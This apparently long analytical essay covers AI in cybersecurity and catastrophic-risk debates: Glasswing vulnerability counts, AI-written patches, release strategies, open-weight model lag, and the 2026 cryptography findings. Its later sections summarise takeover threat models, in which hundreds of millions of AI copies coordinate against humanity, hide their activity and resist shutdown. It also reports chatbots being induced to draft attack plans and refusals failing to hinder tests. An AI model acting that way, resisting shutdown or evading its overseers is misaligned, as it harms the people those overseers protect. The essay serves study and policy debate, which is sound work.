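Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything, so the stages don't form a single sequence.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a separate count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He used Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings, which had 7,349 entries. After removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, he was left with 5,276, of which the ledger listed only 217 as fixed. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193. Poireault describes the 5,276 as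 validated, but many had probably not had an outside check.

The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all the candidates. This is a harsh measure of success, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. A better measure is the 4% of the 5,276 remaining entries that had a fix. According to the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them.

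Nobody has publicly explained why the dashboard shows 629 patches and the ledger 217. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202. The two counts also show different trends. The ledger had listed 27 patches in June, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, but it added only 15 in the two months after September, while the dashboard added 208. By either count, the great majority of reported flaws had no patch.

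Part of the problem is that reports take time to check and many have little value. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. Outside firms confirmed a much larger share, 94% of the findings reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that were already reported or that maintainers would choose not to fix, and curl may be untypical. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

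### Why the two sets of figures can both be right

Mosk's data mostly concern large companies' own products. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can tell its staff to repair it that week, whereas an open-source maintainer may be an unpaid volunteer who first has to check whether a stranger's report is correct. Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. That month it also said that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it gave much the same explanation for the difference in speed.

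The two sources also count flaws at different points. A flaw usually enters Mosk's data when the software's owner publishes a fix, so his data omits most flaws still waiting for one. The ledger includes thousands of these. A ledger for Microsoft or Google might also show a backlog, though probably a smaller one relative to the staff available.

Anthropic wrote in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress on software security. In October it said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Lohn had expected installing patches to be the slow step, but in volunteer-run projects the delay begins much earlier, when someone has to read the vulnerability report.

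### Whether AI can write the patches too

If people can't repair flaws fast enough, they could have AI do it. In August the security company 1Password tested this on six recent flaws, chosen because each needed a complicated repair. Its researchers had two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write thousands of patches.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of LLM-written patches fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. When the researchers gave the models only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31%, and with wrong information it fell to 15%.

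These results probably understate what AI can do with ordinary flaws, since the six were unusually hard. 1Password also acknowledged, after criticism, that its default settings and cost limits may have held the models back. The grading is another weakness. The full paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, explains that the two models graded the patches, including their own. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) objects that, by the paper's own admission, this system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. Missed defects would make the patches look better than they were, so the objection casts doubt on the exact percentages but gives no reason to think the patches were safer.

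Each attempt cost two or three dollars, so a company could generate hundreds of possible patches for a flaw, but someone would still have to check which ones worked. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend keeping skilled engineers who know the code in charge of that step, but volunteer projects lack such engineers.

### Less time between a warning and an attack

A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers have long studied patches to find the flaws they fix. Turning a patch into a working attack used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do this by itself for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. Anthropic's publicly available models could also do it in some cases with their safeguards switched off.

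Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer who discovered that his AI agents could find an unpublished flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, but they often discuss it among many people, and the secret is hard to keep if a hint is enough to find the flaw.

Faster attacks matter most to organisations that update slowly. Suppose a firm installs every patch two weeks after its release. If attackers need a month to work out an attack from the patch, the firm is never exposed to that attack. If they need one day, the firm is exposed for 13 days before it installs each serious patch. More frequent patches are a sign of success for the software's maker, but they also give such a firm more of these periods of exposure.

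### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

Attackers could now work faster, but the records show only a limited change in what they do. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI and disclosed by mid-2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Those 14 included only one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Project Glasswing.

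Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This fits the evidence that AI speeds up attacks, although the figures don't show whether the attackers used AI. Other measures don't show attacks getting faster. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 while the total number of published flaws grew.

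All these figures come from catalogues of attacks that somebody noticed and reported. A flaw that a spy agency uses quietly may not appear in them for years, if ever. The catalogues also count flaws rather than damage, so a flaw used against one website counts as much as a flaw used against thousands of hospitals. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 would barely have changed such a count. A steady number of exploited flaws is good news about ordinary crime but weak evidence about the risk of a rare, enormous attack.

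### Who has gained so far

The data so far suggest that AI has helped defenders more than attackers. This is clearest for the large software companies that had Mythos Preview before attackers did. These companies found and repaired many more flaws, and attacks on newly disclosed flaws in their products did not noticeably increase. Customers who install the patches also benefit.

Volunteer-run projects have gained less because they have repaired only a minority of the thousands of flaws they have learned of. Reporting a flaw doesn't weaken the code, but an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaw. Garrity found 18 cases where someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people sometimes find the same flaws. Nobody has directly measured the effect on organisations that update slowly. The shorter time to attack suggests that they are worse off, and they have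 the fewest benefits to offset the added risk.

This only partly tests the prediction that attackers gain first and defenders later, because the prediction assumes both sides increase their effort together. In 2026 defenders got the better tool first, which should help them at any stage of the contest, so the absence of an early gain for attackers doesn't refute the prediction.

There is also little sign that defenders have reached the later stage, in which they have found and repaired nearly all the flaws. Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew from about 23,000 in May to about 38,000 in November. Some of the growth may come from searching more code, but it is not evidence that the flaws are running out. In the model, more searching eventually favours defenders only if they repair most of what they find. Large companies may be doing that. Open-source projects had patched about one in eight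 reported flaws, although many of the reports were recent.

Defenders may not keep their lead for long. According to Mosk, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models match American models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model by about the end of 2026. Many of the flaws Mythos Preview found would still be unpatched then.

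In the longer run, whether AI helps attackers or defenders depends heavily on new code. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to let programmers catch flaws before they release a program. But Lohn expected AI to give defenders more software to protect, and more complex software, because it makes programs much easier to write.

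## Who gets a dangerous capability first, 2019 to 2026

The large software companies did well in 2026 partly because they had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. If Anthropic had given the same model to everyone on the same day, the result could have been very different. What matters is how long the head start lasts compared with the time defenders need to respond:

exposure = response time − head start

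Defenders who get a capability seven months before attackers do will be ready in time if they need one month to find and repair the weaknesses it reveals, but they will be exposed for five months if they need a year. A developer can lengthen the head start by choosing who gets a model and when, but it usually has little influence over how fast a hospital or a volunteer responds.

### GPT-2 and staged release

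OpenAI made an early attempt to create such a head start in February 2019. It worried that people would use GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, for spam and fake news, so it released a small version first and three larger ones over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, calls this staged release. The pauses between releases gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

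When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it also published its partners' findings. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. The small gain between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

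OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95% of the largest model's output, but warned that it was too inaccurate to rely on alone. For example, if one text in 100 were machine-written and the program wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then out of 10,000 texts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. About five out of six flagged texts would be human-written.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It is hard to judge from this whether staged release works, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so by the end people could partly get elsewhere what OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

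Staged release also depends on keeping the model secure between stages. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or years.

### When publishing helps defenders

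Published research can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which side gains more. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain most if publication leads more people to look for a solution and an effective one exists that is easy to spread.

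Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers may well find the flaw themselves, programmers can usually repair it, and the software's maker can send the repair to every customer. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about openness from computer security and can't assume that publication also favours defenders in AI. A discovery about making a pathogen more dangerous may have no remedy, or only one that is slow to distribute, such as a vaccine. Hardware flaws are also slow to fix, because somebody has to replace each device. If AI makes it easier to deceive people, there may be nothing to repair.

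Publishing a dangerous discovery can reduce exposure or increase it, as two hypothetical cases illustrate. If attackers would find a software flaw in 12 months and defenders in 18, and repairs take a month, keeping the flaw secret leaves users exposed for seven months, while publishing it today exposes them for one. But if it would take 20 years for anyone else to discover a technique for altering a virus, and a vaccine takes two years to develop and distribute, publishing the technique immediately creates two years of exposure. Keeping it secret leaves 20 years in which people might develop protection against whole families of viruses.

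Others could build models similar to GPT-2, which weakened the argument for keeping it secret, but nobody had a cheap and reliable defence against machine-written text.

### Why capabilities spread

Keeping a model private only delays its spread, because training an equally good one keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies images with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends contributed to such savings. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for this accuracy about every nine months. Over four years, the first trend cuts the cost by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 40, for a combined factor of 160, which is fairly close to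 the actual 200.

In the paper's notation, a model's performance p depends on the money i that a developer invests in training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders also reach higher performance (the performance effect).

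A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear first at a few wealthy companies, then at smaller ones, and eventually among individuals. By the time individuals have it, the wealthy companies have something stronger. If costs fell as fast as they did for image classification, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about three and a half years and less than $200,000 after five. Training costs for language models may fall at a different rate.

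In the basic model, everyone keeps spending the same amount and benefits equally from new methods. In practice the leaders' advantage has been larger, because AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and the leading developers increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. But anyone who downloads or steals an AI model's weights avoids the cost of training it, so the lead can disappear in a day.

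### When a lead protects other people

Pilz and colleagues think leading developers could use their advantage to protect everyone else. A strong model can find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing. Even without a better model, a company with more computing power can run more copies for defence than a criminal group can for attack.

Having a better model does not guarantee a defense where attack is inherently easier. Defenders with a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one, because the cure may be harder to design than the toxin. Pilz and colleagues name biotechnology as a field where attack may be easier.

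A lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending a thousand times as much now adds almost no accuracy, and other developers catch up. The outcome then depends on whether the ability favours attack or defence. A ceiling can favour defenders of software, who win in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model once they have repaired every flaw. But defenders would lose if both sides could design any toxin and nobody could make the antidotes.

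The wealthiest developers may not be the first to build a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, the protein-prediction program, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same year, so a modest laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. A company may also fail to notice what its model can do, or may see no profit in building defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments might have to pay for them. Some defences would need legal permission, for example to let an AI act inside a hospital's network without a person approving each step.

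### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers now measure how long a head start closed models have over open-weight ones. They usually take a new open-weight model and look for the earliest closed model that did equally well. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka did this for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), as did Epoch AI in May. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's Barry did so in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

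| Estimate (2026) | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AI Security Institute, July | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | General | 93 days for the best model, 177 for the best American one |

The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025, so the lag on its tests had shortened. Its 2026 range comes from two kinds of test. On short exercises, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In long simulated network attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the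 strongest closed American models.

These figures compare released models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between the best model in a laboratory and the best one anybody can download is probably longer. The AI Security Institute warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

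But some attacks don't require the best model. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on security fixes for Firefox that programmers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's list of its work on *Open-weight models*, the model turned fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For this kind of attack, the head start is already over, and the only protection is to deliver updates faster.

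Open-weight models are also cheap to run. The AI Security Institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with about $85 for similar closed models. Built-in refusals hardly hindered the institute's tests.

### Building protection first

If the head start is only a few months, another option is to prepare defences before they are needed. Defensive acceleration is the proposal to develop protective technology faster than the technology it protects against. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing anything down.

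The blog The Course Correct sets out the case for the idea before criticising it. People normally make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong. They can't do this with a technology whose first failure might be a catastrophe, and they are bad at predicting which technologies will be dangerous. Vaccines and better security tools would help against many threats, including ones nobody has predicted. Controlling every machine that makes DNA is difficult, but a pandemic would be much harder to start if everyone could quickly get vaccines and treatments.

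The Course Correct objects that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, drawing on the security studies debate that Jervis and others began. It adds that a defence can make war more likely. If one nuclear state built a working missile shield, it could strike first with less fear of retaliation, and its rival might feel pressure to act before the shield was ready.

An invented example from the blog shows how a country can have an advantage in defence and still prefer to attack. Country A must spend three times as much to attack its rival, B, as B spends on defence, and six times as much to defend itself as B spends on attack. Attacking therefore reduces A's disadvantage and increases B's advantage, so both have a reason to strike first. If A fortifies its border until it can defend itself for the same amount that B spends on attack, both do relatively better by defending.

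The example also includes a third country with a stockpile of contagious weapons, which it has never used against A because the disease could spread back across the border. A's new fortifications are defensive and protect it from one neighbour. But they also stop people from crossing the border, which removes the third country's reason for restraint and makes A less safe from it.

This objection is strongest for rival states and much weaker for a lone attacker with a pathogen. The Course Correct agrees that in such cases society is always the defender. Even then, the distribution of a defence can matter. A government that vaccinated only its own population could release the disease abroad with less fear of the consequences, whereas sharing the vaccine would also protect the likely victims. The blog recommends choosing defences carefully and investing more in alliances and institutions, rather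 than giving up on defensive technology.

### Anthropic's access tiers

Anthropic has tried to extend the defenders' head start in software by giving different groups different levels of access. On 2 June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, would join the first 50 or so partners. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

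Below this tier, trusted security teams could request the search tools Anthropic had built for its partners. Other customers could use Claude Security, a product that checks code with the company's public models. Anthropic also planned to expand a verification programme to give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks.

The company said it did not simply release the model because doing so would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders, and it knew of no developer that had them. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

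Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number was 200,000, the first 200 partners were one in a thousand. That fraction understates the benefit, because a partner that repairs widely used software protects every customer who installs the update. But a small software company outside the programme still has to search its own code with a weaker model.

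Restrictions on closed models can also take tools away from defenders while attackers keep theirs. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access did not return until 1 July. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared while officials were debating how Anthropic should release the two models. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, matched the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8.

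Supporters of open access argue that defenders benefit from it too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who called this overstated. He pointed out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face has expert staff who can set up a model in an emergency, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would manage.

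### The weaknesses in cryptography

The arguments about secrecy became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and helps to protect American communications. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat".

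The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the agency also wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the government's role to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

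Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI had said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and they did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, but said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses.

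Post-quantum cryptography already offers a defence. It is a set of newer encryption methods that the US standards agency NIST approved to resist future quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses do not affect them. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, an effective solution is available but hard to spread, because organisations have to replace encryption in an enormous number of systems. The two companies had planned to replace their own encryption over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

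The announcement gave defenders guidance without revealing where the weaknesses were. It may still have helped attackers, because knowing that a weakness exists is itself a hint, and AI agents have found software flaws from little more than a hint. Two laboratories also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could.

A pause would reduce the number of dangerous findings that somebody could steal or leak. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies similarly argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research and that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

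The case against a pause depends on what rivals do. If American laboratories are seven months ahead and stop for three while others continue, their lead falls to four months. They would also know less about which systems to replace first. If no rival is close, a pause would do defenders little harm and might prevent a leak. The published measurements can't show which situation holds, because they cover released models and general cyber tasks, not unreleased models doing mathematics.

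### Who is left unprotected

Each policy exposes different people.

| Policy | Who can prepare first | Who is left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open release | Nobody; attackers and defenders start together | Everyone who responds slowly, such as hospitals and volunteer projects |
| Staged release | Researchers who study the early versions | Everyone, if the model leaks or a rival releases a similar one |
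| Restricted access | Selected partners and the users of their software | Organisations outside the programme whose suppliers are outside it too |
| Secret findings | The discoverers and the officials they inform | People who don't know that their systems are vulnerable |
| A pause in research | Nobody, unless defenders use the time to upgrade | Everyone, if a rival makes the discovery first |

Secrecy in the cryptography case makes it harder for people to protect themselves. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that the owner of the money authorised a payment. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin, so its users can't tell how urgently they need to make changes.

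Even a perfectly managed release can't protect an organisation that takes longer to respond than any realistic head start. If a company takes two years to replace its encryption and attackers get the capability seven months after defenders do, the company is exposed for 17 months. New encryption also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, because the thief can read them once the old encryption fails.

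## The dispute over whether catastrophe needs superintelligence, 2022 to 2026

People who study AI risk disagree about whether civilisation could suffer a catastrophe before any AI is generally more capable than humans. Some think a capable tool and a few malicious people would be enough. Others worry about enormous numbers of AI systems that are individually no cleverer than people. Some expect institutions to contain the danger if governments invest in them, and others think only a superintelligence is likely to kill everyone.

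### When people supply the goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most detailed arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what would follow from gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Such a system might actively work against anyone who tried to stop it.

One can accept this and still deny that the machine itself needs all three properties, because people can supply the plans and the understanding of power. An intelligence agency might own an AI that has no goals but is extraordinarily good at entering networks and influencing opinion, while officials choose the targets and decide when to act and when to hide. Stuxnet already worked this way, since its makers did the planning and the program had no aims of its own. If a skilled machine is dangerous enough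 when people direct it, the danger could arrive years before any AI that pursues its own goals.

Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety made the related argument in 2023 that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them can be enough to cause devastation. They listed malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, along with competition between developers, accidents in organisations and AI systems that escape control. They mentioned ChaosGPT, a project in which somebody turned GPT-4 into an agent and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing because the model wasn't capable enough, and its author may have meant it as a stunt, but giving the instruction took almost no effort.

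*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how dangerous capabilities spread, matches kinds of harm to levels of AI. Human-level help could give small groups access to existing weapons whose main obstacle is expertise. The essay includes biological, chemical and cyber weapons in this group but not nuclear weapons, because advice can't remove the physical difficulty of making fissile material. Narrow superhuman ability could produce new weapons that are both cheap and far more destructive. A superintelligence would be a strategic power in its own right. Because the price of any given level of AI keeps falling, the essay recommends controlling the release of powerful models now instead of waiting for superintelligence.

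Its main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but misunderstood the weapons it was trying to make. The essay claims that better technical help would have made those weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Three orders of magnitude would mean about 20,000 deaths instead of about 20. The claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the group also lacked practical skill and its strict hierarchy distorted its judgement. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. A better-informed Aum Shinrikyo would probably have been more dangerous, but nobody knows by how much.

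Terrorism researchers also question whether attackers want complex weapons, since violent groups have usually chosen simple ones, as they did with dynamite. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. The group has used it in combat and in daily operations. Juelich also cites an audit of 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got four leading chatbots to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks.

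A viable plan falls short of an attack, and the investigators might have written something similar without AI. The interviews are better evidence that terrorists find AI useful. But they concern a group that already had weapons and fighters, so they are at least as consistent with a gradual increase in conventional killing as with a leap to mass destruction.

Critics also question whether misuse could be an existential catastrophe, since people might recover even from a terrible attack. Some defenders of the capability argument answer that one person or a small clique could use AI to take permanent control, and humanity would lose control of its future even if most people survived. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) likewise treats control of humanity by a small unelected group as a bad outcome, even if everyone is materially well off.

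This answer works under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But an argument that AI could help a small group seize power gives little reason to think that it could help a terrorist cause extinction. The two dangers can also call for opposite policies, because limiting the best models to a few trusted organisations keeps them from terrorists but gives those organisations more power over everyone else. *It's 2030* therefore favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

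### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) asks what would happen if AI systems no more capable than skilled people coordinated to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of whether they would want to for later. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

His argument rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Once a developer has trained the first human-level system, it can use the same computers to run copies:

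copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

As an illustration, suppose training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so running one copy continuously takes about 3 × 10^21 operations a year. The computation used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky estimates the number of AI copies at several hundred million, which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and research ways to run more cheaply, so their number might grow into the billions.

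The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much, the same budget would support three million copies, roughly the workforce of the world's largest employers. That would still be a lot of skilled labour, but not a rival population, and humanity would have more time to react as the number grew.

Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs but not stop them, because they could recruit human allies or hide what they were doing on machines that seemed to be working normally. To the objection that AIs would lack bodies, he replies that we should be worried if a population of highly skilled humans as large as our own were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet from another planet. He also argues that the many companies and governments owning AIs would not balance each other if the AIs cooperated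 with one another instead of with their owners.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the copies would coordinate. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, on average 300 would do so. But copies of the same model probably wouldn't behave independently. They might all stay silent or all refuse to take part, and this calculation can't determine which. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since people in civil wars can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

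It is also debatable whether this scenario avoids superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence includes a collective form, in which a large number of lesser minds together far outperform any existing group. Hundreds of millions of closely coordinated AIs might meet that definition, although no single one would. Karnofsky and people who say that only a superintelligence could defeat humanity therefore disagree partly about whether to judge the AIs individually or as a group.

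### Whether institutions can absorb the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that people should plan for AI as they would for other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend). They recommended resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

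Narayanan and Kapoor described what they considered the median outcome and did not put probabilities on others. This leaves more room for agreement than the argument around their essay suggests. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster also expects no disaster in the median outcome. But policy on catastrophe depends mainly on how likely the worst outcomes are, which a median doesn't show.

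Narayanan and Kapoor developed their argument about misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI was changing the job market slowly but thought that its cyber and biological risks might justify restricting what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their reasons for expecting slow economic change don't apply to misuse, because a business has to redesign its work before it benefits from AI, whereas an attacker can use a new capability at once. They think the danger from misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on how well society prepares.

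They argue against relying on restrictions because restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls were enormously costly but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government might have to license models, ban open weights and control what researchers publish, then do the same for the next technology. If one discovery then made training much cheaper, all these restrictions could fail at once.

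Resilience means spreading protection across many places. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. For software, they recommend extending security testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

Automated programs that find software flaws are a precedent for narrow superhuman ability. They have worked for years on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download many of these programs. They became standard tools for defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. So a superhuman tool does not automatically bring catastrophe, even when it is freely available.

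Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in the internet's painful early years, teenagers could take down major websites, but companies learned from those attacks. This precedent is less reassuring for biology, because society might not get the same chance to learn from an engineered pandemic.

Another weakness is that resilience needs many governments and agencies to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They show that good preparation would be better than permanent restrictions, but a country might get neither.

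*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress, and that people can keep it safe through control alone, without aligning its goals with theirs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it is not evidence against the thesis. The dispute over speed matters more because, if AI can do most of the work of improving AI, institutions that take decades to adapt might have only a few years to do so.

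### Why extinction may be a separate problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They reason that because developers train modern AI and don't design its goals directly, a very capable system would probably end up with goals nobody intended. Almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference. Humanity would lose the resulting conflict, as a beginner loses to a chess program whose moves they can't predict, and would not get a second attempt.

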